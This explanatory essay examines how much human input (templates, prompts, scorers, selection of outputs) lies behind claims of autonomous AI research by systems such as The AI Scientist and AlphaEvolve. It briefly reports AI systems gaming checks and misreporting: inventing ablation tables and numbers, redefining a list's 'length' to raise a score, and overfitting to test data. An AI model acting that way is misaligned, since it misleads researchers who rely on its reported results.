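# Auditing how much human work lies behind claims of autonomous AI research

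## What a claim of autonomous AI research asserts

Autonomous AI research is research that an AI system carries out with little or no help from people. Companies and universities have built systems that propose an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiments and write a paper on the results. Many of these systems study machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. People still supply the question, some starting code, a way of scoring results, corrections along the way, and the decision about which outputs to show. Auditing a claim of autonomy means working out how much of a result came from people and how much from the AI.

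### Models, scaffolds and agents

A *model* is a trained neural network. Most of the models relevant here are language models, which take in text and return text. On its own, a model cannot open a file, run a program or retain information between sessions. A *software scaffold* is the program around the model that lets it do these things. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists the usual parts: a loop, a set of tools, a way to choose what goes into the model's limited input, and a memory that lasts between sessions.

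The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with text that may contain a request, for example to run a training script. The scaffold runs the script, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which replies again. This loop continues until the task looks complete or the time or money runs out. An *agent* is the model and the scaffold together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

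"Harness" and "scaffold" are interchangeable for most purposes. Some writers use "scaffold" for the prompts and tool definitions that developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the program that then runs them. This distinction is hard to maintain because, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out, in practice the running program keeps rebuilding the prompts.

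Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the model and its harness, or scaffold, working together. This matters for an audit because a good score may be partly due to the engineers who wrote the harness. *Human scaffolding* is a wider term for everything people supply towards a result, including the software scaffold, the starting code, the question, the scoring rule, the corrections and the selection of outputs. *Scaffolding inflation* is the mistake of crediting the model with what people supplied.

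### The stages of a research project

A typical machine-learning project tries a change to how a neural network learns and measures whether the change helped. People can take part in every stage, including those an AI system performs.

| Stage | What happens | How people can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Someone settles what to find out | They name the field, the topic or the exact question |
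| Idea | Someone proposes a method and a plan to test it | They give example ideas or throw out weak ones |
| Code | Someone writes a program that carries out the test | They supply working code for the system to modify |
| Experiments | The program runs and produces measurements | They write the scoring rule, restart crashed runs, grant more time |
| Analysis | Someone decides what the measurements mean | They point out an error or ask for a missing comparison |
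| Paper | Someone writes up the work | They supply a layout, edit the text or ask for a rewrite |
| Review | Readers judge whether the work is sound and new | They choose which papers to submit, and where |

Published lists divide the work differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists four stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports a division into six kinds of task, which adds communication and the study of other people's work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents, lists six phases, beginning with deciding what to work on and what to continue. It adds that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

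How complete "end-to-end" sounds depends on where the list of research steps starts and stops. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its university partners, goes from idea to paper to automatic review, but its user first specifies the subfield. None of the three lists includes choosing among finished papers as a separate step.

The amount of human input also varies between stages of research. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that AI is reliable on structured work with tools but fragile on new ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement. Agents4Science, a conference whose accepted papers all listed an AI model as first author, required authors to disclose how much of each stage was AI work. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) similarly found more human involvement in hypotheses and experimental design than in data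 analysis and writing. The disclosures are self-reports in four broad bands (one runs from 50 to 95 per cent AI), so they are better evidence of where people helped than of how much. Still, they suggest that counting lines of code or text is a poor way to measure human work, since a person can contribute a good question in a single sentence.

### An invented project

Suppose two researchers spend two hours deciding to study whether a small image classifier learns faster when it sees the easy pictures first. They give an agent a code base that a colleague spent 40 hours building. The code loads the pictures, trains the classifier and measures its accuracy. Then the researchers start the agent and go home for the weekend.

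By Monday the model has produced twenty papers. For each one, it proposed a way of ordering the pictures, wrote all the new code, ran the experiments and wrote all the text. The researchers spend half an hour reading each draft. Several repeat known methods, a few have bugs, and most have unremarkable results. The researchers submit the best one to a workshop, and the reviewers accept it.

The researchers can now truthfully announce that an AI wrote an accepted paper and that no human changed a word of it. But people spent 52 hours on it: 2 on the question, 40 on the code and 10 on reading. They picked a question that small experiments could answer, and their colleague's code ruled out a whole class of mistakes before the model wrote anything. The *selection ratio*, the number of candidates the system produced for each one that people kept, was twenty to one, and the researchers can announce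 the accepted paper without mentioning the other nineteen.

### One-off and per-result input

Those 52 hours are of two kinds. The code base is *one-off input*: people do the work once and reuse it for many results. Choosing a question and reading twenty drafts is *per-result input*, because the researchers must do it again for the next paper. If the one-off work takes F hours and the per-result work takes v hours, the average human time per paper over n papers is

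F/n + v

With F = 40 and v = 12, one paper takes 52 hours of human work. Ten papers take 16 hours each, and a hundred take 12.4 hours each. The average never falls below 12 hours, and the total keeps growing with each paper. At a hundred papers, halving the work on the code base would save 0.2 hours per paper, while halving the reading would save 5 hours.

The number of human hours per paper can vary widely for the same system, depending on how many papers share the same setup work. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of The AI Scientist, gives about 3.5 hours per manuscript, from 25 hours of work on seven manuscripts (excluding 5 hours of installation). Fifteen of the 25 hours went into a *template*, working experiment code that people write and the system then modifies. If the other ten hours had grown in proportion to the number of manuscripts, seventy manuscripts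 from the same template would have taken about 1.6 hours each. A single manuscript on a new topic, with its own template, would have taken about 16 hours.

In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in a study of alloy surfaces that an agent carried out under human oversight. They logged sixteen *interventions*, human actions that changed what the system did. Four were technical corrections, which they stored as reusable instructions and expect to require almost no human effort per study when spread over later studies. The other twelve set the goal, changed it or approved a decision, and they treat this oversight as the human work that will remain. The distinction seems broadly right to me, but the reduction in human work is still a prediction because they report only one study.

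A one-off input may be useful only for results on related topics. One of the four corrections was an energy threshold for discarding simulations in which the metal surface had rearranged itself, which would be of no use in a project on proteins. Similarly, the invented code base could be reused for any number of papers about ordering pictures, but not for papers about language models. If every result is on a new topic, work that looked one-off becomes per-result work.

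### Three meanings of "autonomous"

People who call a piece of AI research autonomous may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The claim that no human edited the output is the narrowest and the easiest to check, by comparing the system's files with the published ones. It doesn't cover other human work, such as selecting outputs or giving instructions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) states that The AI Scientist's submitted papers had no human modification, and also that the team filtered outputs by hand at each stage. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), a project on medical scanning, the agent wrote every line of code, but the part that handled the scanner's geometry took many rounds of human supervision.

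The evidence for a claim that **no human acted during the run** is a log of everything people did between start and finish, and the claim's accuracy depends on which actions the log counts. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes an agent for research on recommender systems with a "fully autonomous mode" in which people still select the ideas and step in when the agent meets a problem it cannot solve. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) limits the human role to interventions recorded in a table. However, its cost estimate adds one to two hours a day of "passive oversight", which involved human action because it included unblocking the agent when it got stuck.

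A claim of autonomy also depends on what counts as part of the run. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of multi-hour research tasks without human help, but the run begins after a researcher has set the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a similar gap. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without involvement from its *user*, so work that the builders put in beforehand does not count against the agent's autonomy.

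**The system would do as well on a new question without its builders.** This is the claim most readers probably take away, and no record of a past run can establish it. Someone, preferably not one of the builders, has to test the system on new questions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) observes that present systems usually work in domains that humans chose, with objectives and permitted actions largely fixed in advance. King, who led the early "robot scientist" projects, wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability and generality (the range of domains in which a system works). By that standard, this third claim is about generality and capability as well as autonomy.

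The invented project passes on the first two counts, because nobody edited the paper or intervened in the agent's work over the weekend. The selection came afterwards. It is unknown whether the agent could handle a question about language models in another laboratory, without a code base or someone to read twenty drafts.

Scales that rank systems by level of autonomy are partly meant to distinguish such cases. King's scale has six levels. The one in *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five, including a level for systems that carry out the research while humans keep the authority to verify and accept it.

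Human involvement does not prove that a system needed it. As King notes, people may closely supervise a highly capable system for safety or legal reasons. A log of interventions records what people did, but finding out whether their help was necessary requires running the system again without it.

### Why forecasters care

*AI research automation* is the share of AI research and development that AI does without human labour, though Toner and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds the work up. One common indicator is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. If AI did most of the work of improving AI, each better system could help to build the next one sooner. *Takeoff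 speed* is how fast capability would then grow. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, write that forecasts of explosive progress depend on agents automating AI research, so forecasters need to know how much of that research agents do alone. A forecaster who believed the weekend paper's announcement might assume zero human hours per paper, when the true average is 52 for a single paper and 12.4 over a hundred. Even if the two researchers ran a thousand copies of the agent, they would still need ten hours of reading for every paper they published.

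## Starting code, prompts and fixed workflows

People do part of the work behind an AI research result before the run begins, by writing code for the system to build on, instructions for the model, and a program that fixes the order of the steps. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist is a good case to study because the company released the code of two versions, and outsiders have tested or read both. The 2024 version needs a new template for each topic. Sakana designed the 2025 version to work without one.

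### The template-based version

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from a working experiment. People supply this experiment as a template, a small program that trains a neural network, measures the result and plots it. One template trains a language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. People also supply one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate (the size of the steps used to adjust the network during training), and a blank paper with a conference's style and section headings.

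1. The model proposes about fifty new ideas based on the template and the seed ideas. It scores each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database of papers to discard ideas that are too close to published work.
2. Aider, a coding assistant built around a language model, plans a list of experiments for an idea and edits the template to carry out the first.
3. The scaffold runs the edited program. If the program crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and can try again up to four times.
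4. Aider takes notes on the results, revises the plan and edits the program for the next experiment. It can do this for up to five experiments.
5. Aider edits the plotting code and fills in the blank paper section by section. The model has twenty rounds of literature search in which to find references.

Lu and colleagues built their three templates from other people's public code. The language-model template is a modified copy of NanoGPT, a popular teaching repository. The template for diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, came from the tiny-diffusion repository. The third drew on two public reimplementations of an earlier study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has learned to fit its training examples. An estimate of the team's own hours would not include this earlier work.

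The template also determines much of the science, because it fixes the data, the measurements and the baseline that a new idea has to beat. The system's automatic reviewer criticised one of the diffusion papers for using only simple two-dimensional data, but Lu and colleagues explain that they had restricted the system to those datasets. The model can also correct errors in the template. The team forgot to create a results folder in the grokking template, and in every run that produced a paper, the model had found and fixed the mistake.

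### An outside test

The figure of 3.5 human hours per manuscript comes from a test by Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), reported in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They had assumed that a prompt would be enough to start the system, but they had to write a template. Baumgart, then a third-year computer science student, wrote a program that learns from 100,000 film ratings to predict how people would rate other films. Existing code would have needed rewriting too, because the system accepts templates only in its own format. The research goal was to make such recommender systems use less energy. The system used the May 2024 release of GPT-4o.

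The system added ten ideas to the two seed ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or invented numbers. The novelty check passed all twelve ideas, including well-known ones such as micro-batching (training on a few examples at a time) and a seed idea that had already appeared in papers under the same name. Beel and colleagues suspect that the check matches keywords without comparing the papers' content.

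Besides installing the system and writing the template, people thought of seed ideas, reviewed outputs and refined results. Beel and colleagues estimate that a student would need 20 to 40 hours to write a paper of similar quality, and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, which makes the system 3 to 11 times faster. This speed-up depends on seven manuscripts sharing one template. A single paper on a new topic would take about 16 human hours with the system, so the same estimates give a speed-up of 0.6 to 2.4 times. At the low end, an experienced researcher would finish sooner without the system. Beel and colleagues expect a second template of the same kind to take less time, and one for a more complex experiment to take more.

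Papoyan, in *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated the test at the University of Siegen, where Beel and Baumgart also work. Three of eight experiments failed (38 per cent), and the novelty check passed four of five ideas, though all five were already known. The agreement with the earlier test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Papoyan used the same model, the same film ratings, the same type of recommender system and a similar prompt. Both failure rates come from a 2024 model and are a poor guide to current ones.

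Papoyan started from an existing template, so the human time in that account is mainly setup, which took about seven hours. Beel and colleagues' figure of 3.5 hours measured human work, but Papoyan's account gives it as the time the system takes to produce a paper.

### The template-free version

In the template-free version, people first describe a topic, for example by pasting in a workshop's theme. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the model then writes short research proposals before any experiment code exists. After people choose a proposal, the model writes a program to test it and improves the program by *tree search*.

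Each point in the tree, or node, is a complete program together with its results. The scaffold runs the program and marks the node as "buggy" if the program crashes or if a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots. It then picks several nodes to work on in parallel, and for each one the model writes a repaired program if the node is buggy or an improved one if it works. A model chooses which working nodes to develop further by comparing their scores, training behaviour and plots. The template-based version could only build on its latest edit, whereas tree search can go back to an earlier program when a change turns out badly.

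The search always goes through the same four stages, each with a limit on the number of nodes.

| Stage | Task | Ends when | Node limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get a simple version of the experiment working | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
| 2 | Tune settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable and the program runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3 | Carry out the research idea | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
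| 4 | Remove or change components to see which ones mattered | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

After each stage, a model picks the best program to start the next one, and the scaffold reruns that program with different random numbers to check that the result was not luck. The blogger codepointer, who read the released code, points out in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature* that the four stages are hard-coded, and calls the system "autonomous inside a scaffold". The model chooses what to try within a stage, but the engineers decided that every project needs a tuned baseline, repeated runs and a test of each component, all of which a new research student has to learn. They made this decision once, and it takes no further human time on a new topic.

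The prompts also contain a lot of practical knowledge. Yamada and colleagues print many of them in their 2026 paper. The coding prompt includes lines of Python to copy, a reminder to scale the network's inputs properly, and a ready-made structure for saving results. Another prompt has the model look for the biggest problem in an experiment, but forbids it to criticise weak statistics "because we'll take care of that later".

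People also help with the data. The prompt lists ten example datasets from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models and data. If a dataset is not there, people can download it, store it locally and add instructions for using it to the prompt. One of the three papers that Sakana submitted to a workshop used pictures of crop pests and diseases from outside Hugging Face, so someone presumably took these steps.

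The crop paper's topic probably also came from a human decision. The team first had the system generate about twenty ideas, then changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as farming, finance and public health, and got about twenty more (Yamada et al., 2025). One of the three submitted papers came from this second batch, and only the crop paper is about such an application.

Finally, people wrote prompts specifically for the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which focused on negative results in deep learning. The writing prompt names the workshop, describes its aims, and gives the page limit and advice on each section, including a note that the findings may be negative. The list of author contributions credits Lange with tailoring the paper-writing process to the workshop.

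### Does the template-free version need human code?

Yamada and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the new version "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". In the week the new version was released, lovkush, a blogger who had been experimenting with the template-based version, checked this claim against the code. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, he noted that the first prompt in the report's appendix asks for ideas that can be done "starting from the provided codebase". He found the same instruction in perform_ideation.py, along with a place where the scaffold inserts code into the prompt. The repository also contained Python files that looked like templates, but they were generic code for loading data and training a network, and would have suited many research questions.

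He concluded that the claim was literally false, although human code mattered less than before. He warned that he had read the paper quickly and might have misunderstood something.

He may well have been reading an old file. Its default setting is "nanoGPT", the name of a template from the 2024 version, and codepointer found that idea generation runs in a different file, perform_ideation_temp_free.py. The prompt in the appendix has slots for a workshop description and earlier ideas but none for code, so "the provided codebase" may be a leftover phrase that refers to nothing. Yamada and colleagues still included the phrase when they printed the prompt in 2026, shortly before stating that this version writes its first experiment code from scratch.

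On the other hand, the program that launches a run passes the location of a code file to the function that writes out the chosen idea. This suggests that users can attach starting code to an idea, but it doesn't show that Sakana did so for the workshop papers. The company released the data from those experiments, so an auditor could compare the first program in each tree with the Python files in the repository. Long identical passages would be strong evidence that the model was given starting code.

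The claim holds if a template means a working experiment on the topic. A table in the 2025 report compares the two versions on this basis, listing "topic-specific" code for the older system and "domain-general" code for the newer one. The model still had human-written code to work from, at least in the coding prompt. Sakana's later descriptions are more careful. The 2026 paper refers to "much less prior guidance", and Sakana AI's announcement of that paper refers to "much more freedom".

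A note in the repository is more informative about how much templates help. It says, as quoted by lovkush, that the template-free version "doesn't necessarily produce better papers than v1", especially when a strong template is available. It also says that the template-based version has "high success rates" and the template-free version has lower ones. lovkush points out that neither the original announcement nor the technical report includes this note. The developers' admission is notable, but they give no numbers. The two versions also differ in their search method and in other ways, so we can't tell from the note how much of the difference is due to the template.

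Other developers have described similar input more openly. *CodeScientist* (2025) presents a "semi-automated" system that builds experiments from *codeblocks*, which are example code for common operations such as querying a language model. One of its prompts includes a warning that without the required codeblocks the system is "highly unlikely to build the experiment". According to *CodeScientist*, earlier systems mostly explored variants of existing code bases or similarly narrow sets of designs.

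### Comparing the final code with the template

An auditor can measure the model's contribution to the code by comparing the final program with the one that people supplied. Beel and colleagues did this by counting characters. The first round of editing added 529 characters, or 8 per cent, to a template of 6,260, and the next four added 118, 83, 66 and 21. Their abstract gives 8 per cent as the average for each round, but only the first round added that much. Over all five rounds, the seven programs that worked grew by between 6 and 25 per cent, with an average of about 13 per cent. Papoyan found changes of only 0 to 0.3 per cent per round, but overstates the contrast by comparing them with the 8 per cent, because Beel and colleagues' later rounds were small as well.

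Counting characters also misses rewriting. If the model replaces a line with a different one of the same length, the total doesn't change. A *diff*, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program, shows the replacement.

Beel and colleagues took the small changes as a sign that the system adapts poorly. But the amount of new code is a bad measure of its importance. Suppose the colleague's code base in the invented image classifier project has 2,000 lines. It shows the classifier the pictures in random order, and the classifier needs 20 passes through them to reach 80 per cent accuracy. In run A, the model replaces the line that shuffles the pictures with one that sorts them from easy to hard. In run B, it adds 1,000 lines that draw charts, print progress messages and organise files.

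| | Lines changed or added | As a share of the template | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | 0% | 20 |
| Run A | 1 | 0.05% | 15 |
| Run B | 1,000 | 50% | 20 |

The model wrote one line of code in run A and a thousand in run B, but it made a discovery only in run A. An auditor can find this out by undoing each change and rerunning the experiment. The classifier needs 20 passes again when the sorting line is removed from run A, whereas removing the thousand lines from run B only loses some charts.

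Even the sorting line may depend heavily on the colleague's work. The code base may have already calculated a difficulty score for every picture, in which case the model only had to choose to use it. The model did much more of the research if it had to work out what makes a picture difficult. An auditor therefore has to read the template as well as the diff, and look for options that the template's author had already built in.

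Some new code did little. One of the papers that Lu and colleagues examined closely describes a diffusion model with two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. In the diff, the main changed passage grows from 19 lines to 55. Some of the new code expands the detail branch's input from two numbers to four, but the program then uses only the first two, so the expansion has almost no effect. The method did improve the results on some datasets. Lu and colleagues suspect this was because the two branches worked as separate specialists, which is not the explanation in the generated paper.

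A worse case in Beel and colleagues' test began with a seed idea for a form of cross-validation that needs less computation. Cross-validation checks a model by splitting the data into parts and testing on each part in turn. The system added 818 characters of code, about the average for the seven programs that worked. The program was supposed to try splitting the data into 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but it used 2 every time, which made the experiment worthless.

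When there is no template, an auditor can start from the first program in the search tree. The template-free version saves the code, plan and results of every node, so the auditor can see when an important line first appeared. The auditor should also compare that first program with the code in the prompts. Beel and colleagues recommend that all AI-generated research come with such logs, including the original prompts and the abandoned runs.

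### Listing the instructions

A diff leaves out what people contributed in words. To cover this, an auditor can collect every prompt and setting and check whether each would have to change for a new topic. Those that wouldn't are one-off inputs. For the template-free version, the list might begin like this.

| Input | Would a new topic need a different version? |
|---|---|
| The four stages and their stopping rules | No, within machine learning |
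| Coding rules and the structure for saving results | No |
| The ten example datasets | Only if none of them suits the topic |
| The writing prompt for the workshop | Only for a different venue |
| The description of the topic | Yes |
| The request for ideas about practical applications | Yes |
| The crop pictures and instructions for using them | Yes |

The list should include earlier versions of each prompt, because the final wording may have taken many failed attempts. For example, an early writing prompt for the template-based version always required a table of ablations. The model sometimes invented one when it had not run the experiments, so Lu and colleagues added an instruction to include only results that it had directly observed. Adding that one sentence depended on someone reading the papers closely enough to notice the invented tables.

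### Running the system without the template

To find out whether the system needed the help, someone has to run it again without the template, using the same model and questions. A diff or a list of instructions can't show this. The template-based version can't start without a template, so the tester would give it a stub file in the right format that only loads the data. A third set of runs with generic training code would help separate the benefit of having any working program from the benefit of having one written for the topic.

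Suppose a tester runs the system 20 times with each kind of starting code. It produces a sound experiment in 12 runs with the full template (60 per cent), 9 with generic code (45 per cent) and 4 with the stub (20 per cent). The full template beats the stub by 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 28 points, so the template almost certainly helped. It beats the generic code by 15 points, with a margin of about 31, so that difference could easily be chance.

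The tester would need about 170 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of 15 points. At the 2024 cost of up to $15 per paper, each set of runs would cost up to about $2,550. If a person spent half an hour checking each run, each set would also take 85 hours of human work.

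## Human-chosen questions and scoring rules

People also choose a research system's goal, often by writing a *scorer*, a program or procedure that rates candidate results. A fixed scorer turns research into a search in which the system proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the score improves, and tries another.

In the invented image classifier project, the researchers could score each version of the training code by how many passes through the pictures it needs to reach 80 per cent accuracy.

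```
goal     = "Reach 80% accuracy in fewer passes"  # PERSON, each problem
baseline = open("train.py")                      # PERSON, each problem
editable = "the code that orders the pictures"   # PERSON, each problem
score(p) = -(passes that program p needs)        # PERSON, each problem

best = baseline                                  # PERSON, once
repeat until the budget runs out:                # PERSON, once
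    candidate = model.edit(best, editable, goal) # PERSON, once
    if score(candidate) > score(best):           # PERSON, once
        best = candidate                         # PERSON, once
return best                                      # PERSON, once
```

People wrote every line. The model supplies an edit each time the loop requests one, perhaps thousands in total. People only had to write the last six lines once, since those would work for any problem, but they would have to write new versions of the first four for each new problem.

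### Searching for better code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs a more elaborate version of this loop. In a diagram in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". The user supplies a starting program, comments that mark which blocks of code the system may change, and a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. The scaffold stores every scored program in a database. In each round, it picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and a Gemini model proposes edits. Keeping many programs, not just the best one, lets the search return to an unusual approach later.

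AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known procedures for 13 other matrix sizes. The team then tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. These comparisons are with published results, which are harder to beat on a much-studied problem than on one that few people have worked on.

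The team chose the problems and carefully designed the scorer for the multiplication task. Mathematicians already knew how to restate the task as breaking a three-dimensional array into as few simple pieces as possible, with one multiplication per piece. The scorer ran each candidate program from many random starting points. It rewarded programs for reaching a low number of pieces and for reaching it from a larger share of the starting points, so the search could make progress between records. It also rounded the answers to whole or half numbers to ensure that solutions were exact. For some grid sizes, the team got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, although the 48-multiplication result came from a simple starting program.

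Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is a much smaller system. According to the blog techntrek (2026), it has three files. The agent may edit only the one that trains a small language model, so it can't change the data or the evaluation. A person writes the agent's instructions in the third file. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, and fewer bits mean better predictions. Measuring per byte keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

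According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, these changes made a larger model train 11 per cent faster. Karpathy chose the problem, the metric and the baseline, which was existing training code. The result is therefore an improvement on that code, and it does not show how much a skilled person would have improved the same code in two days.

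### A comparison with human researchers

The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, which Anthropic researchers built in 2026, does come with a human comparison. The agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score a method by the "performance gap recovered":

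PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong student that learned from it, and C is the same student's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 per cent, the student 75 and the correctly trained student 80, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

People chose the problem, the scoring metric, both models, the datasets and the baselines. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

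The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. They could invent new methods while the researchers tuned old ones, and they started with the researchers' baseline code. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so that "essentially our test set is a validation set", as Wen and colleagues put it. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from picking whatever happened to suit the test data. This selection probably doesn't account for most of the gap, because the best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets the agents hadn't used in their search. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried a third on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. The team suspects it set up this last test poorly.

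Wen and colleagues also tested how much human-chosen research directions helped the agents. In one set of runs, they gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely described direction, and in another they gave none. The agents with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, while the others soon converged on a few ideas. A list of directions takes little time to write, so counting human hours would badly understate its value. More detailed guidance did not help; in smaller development runs, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow than when they planned their own work.

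### Problems taken from published papers

Google's ScientistTwo covers more of the research process. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, describe it as "fully autonomous". It looks for weaknesses in a published method, proposes and tests improvements, works out which components helped and writes a paper. The team tried it on 107 problems from papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. For each problem, human researchers had already chosen the question, the datasets and the measures of success, written working code and developed a method to beat. Google's team selected the papers, using filters such as whether the results were reproducible.

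ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems, or 80 per cent. The average gain was 25.2 per cent, but the median was 7.7 per cent, so a few very large gains raised the average. Both figures leave out the 21 failures, and counting each failure as zero would reduce the average to about 20 per cent. On the 33 problems for which the team analysed costs, a run took two to three days and cost $3,765 on average.

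ScientistTwo is compared with the method as originally published. Its authors had to find the question and get a first solution working, whereas ScientistTwo started from their solution. A closer comparison would give other researchers the same paper and code, and the same three days to work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that most of the evidence comes from the system's developers.

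Some of the 86 successes could also be luck. The system tries up to eight ideas per problem and picks the best one by its results on the full set of test data. If a worthless idea has a 10 per cent chance of beating the published result by luck, the chance that at least one of eight such ideas beats it is 57 per cent. The real risk is probably much smaller, because an idea has to do well on several datasets and the system rejects gains that it can't trace to the new idea. Testing the chosen ideas on new data would still be the best check.

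The rule for accepting a result is another human choice. Nam and colleagues compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, an earlier system that tries to improve a single number from each paper. Both systems improved a model for medical time series, largely through standard adjustments to its training. AutoSOTA counted its 4.45 per cent gain in accuracy as a success. ScientistTwo's version beat the baseline on five of six measures, but the system discarded it because the gain did not come from the new idea being tested.

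### Stating a problem and revising its scorer

A finished scorer may be only a few lines long, so it is easy to underestimate the work behind it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each, and published several papers on their results.

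Participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One typical participant started with a series of short runs, changing the setup each time, before running any experiment for several days. Sometimes the scorer was correct but didn't usefully guide the search. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces) as possible. The system easily found the obvious solutions, but the scorer then gave no indication of whether a new attempt was getting closer to a better one. The mathematician asked whether the scorer could give credit for partial solutions, and a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each edge the hyperplanes missed.

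The size of the penalty matters. Suppose, for example, that a solution's score is the number of hyperplanes plus a penalty for each missed edge, and the system searches for the lowest score.

| Solution | Cost with a penalty of 2 | Cost with a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hyperplanes, no edges missed | 6 | 6 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 3 edges missed | 11 | 6.5 |
| 5 hyperplanes, 1 edge missed | 7 | 5.5 |
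| 5 hyperplanes, no edges missed | 5 | 5 |

With either penalty, a solution that misses one edge scores better than one that misses three. But with a penalty of 0.5, an incomplete solution scores better than the complete one with six hyperplanes, so the system might return an answer that doesn't solve the problem. Choosing the penalty takes some understanding of both the mathematics and the search.

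Other revisions closed loopholes. One participant found that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant, which raised the score without any mathematical progress. Another said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Even a scorer without loopholes may cover only part of the question. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study that used AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, the scorer tested each candidate on a finite list of examples. Mathematicians would still have to prove that a candidate with a perfect score works in general.

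Some of the work was done by AlphaEvolve's in-house experts rather than the mathematicians. These experts had spent months learning how to state problems in ways that suited the system. For example, one problem was to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. Asking for an arrangement worked less well than asking for a search program that improves an arrangement within a time limit. The developers put this knowledge into the prompt of an AI assistant, which then drafted the problem statement, starting program and scorer for each new user. The drafts often needed correction, but they saved the mathematicians from writing code.

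The number of experiments is a poor measure of how much thought went into them. Bäuerle and colleagues did not report how many hours participants spent on each problem, and one participant liked being able to try an idea as soon as it came to mind. The study is better evidence that people learn what they want partly by seeing what the system produces, so they can't do all their work before the run.

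### Do these results show autonomy?

Some researchers think formulating the question is the hard part of research. Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot choose hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by optimizing a score. When they gave agents open questions from two unpublished papers, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a plasma physics study, similarly argues that people should judge which conjectures deserve sustained computing time. On this view, AlphaEvolve and the other three systems automated the work that remained after people had done the hardest thinking.

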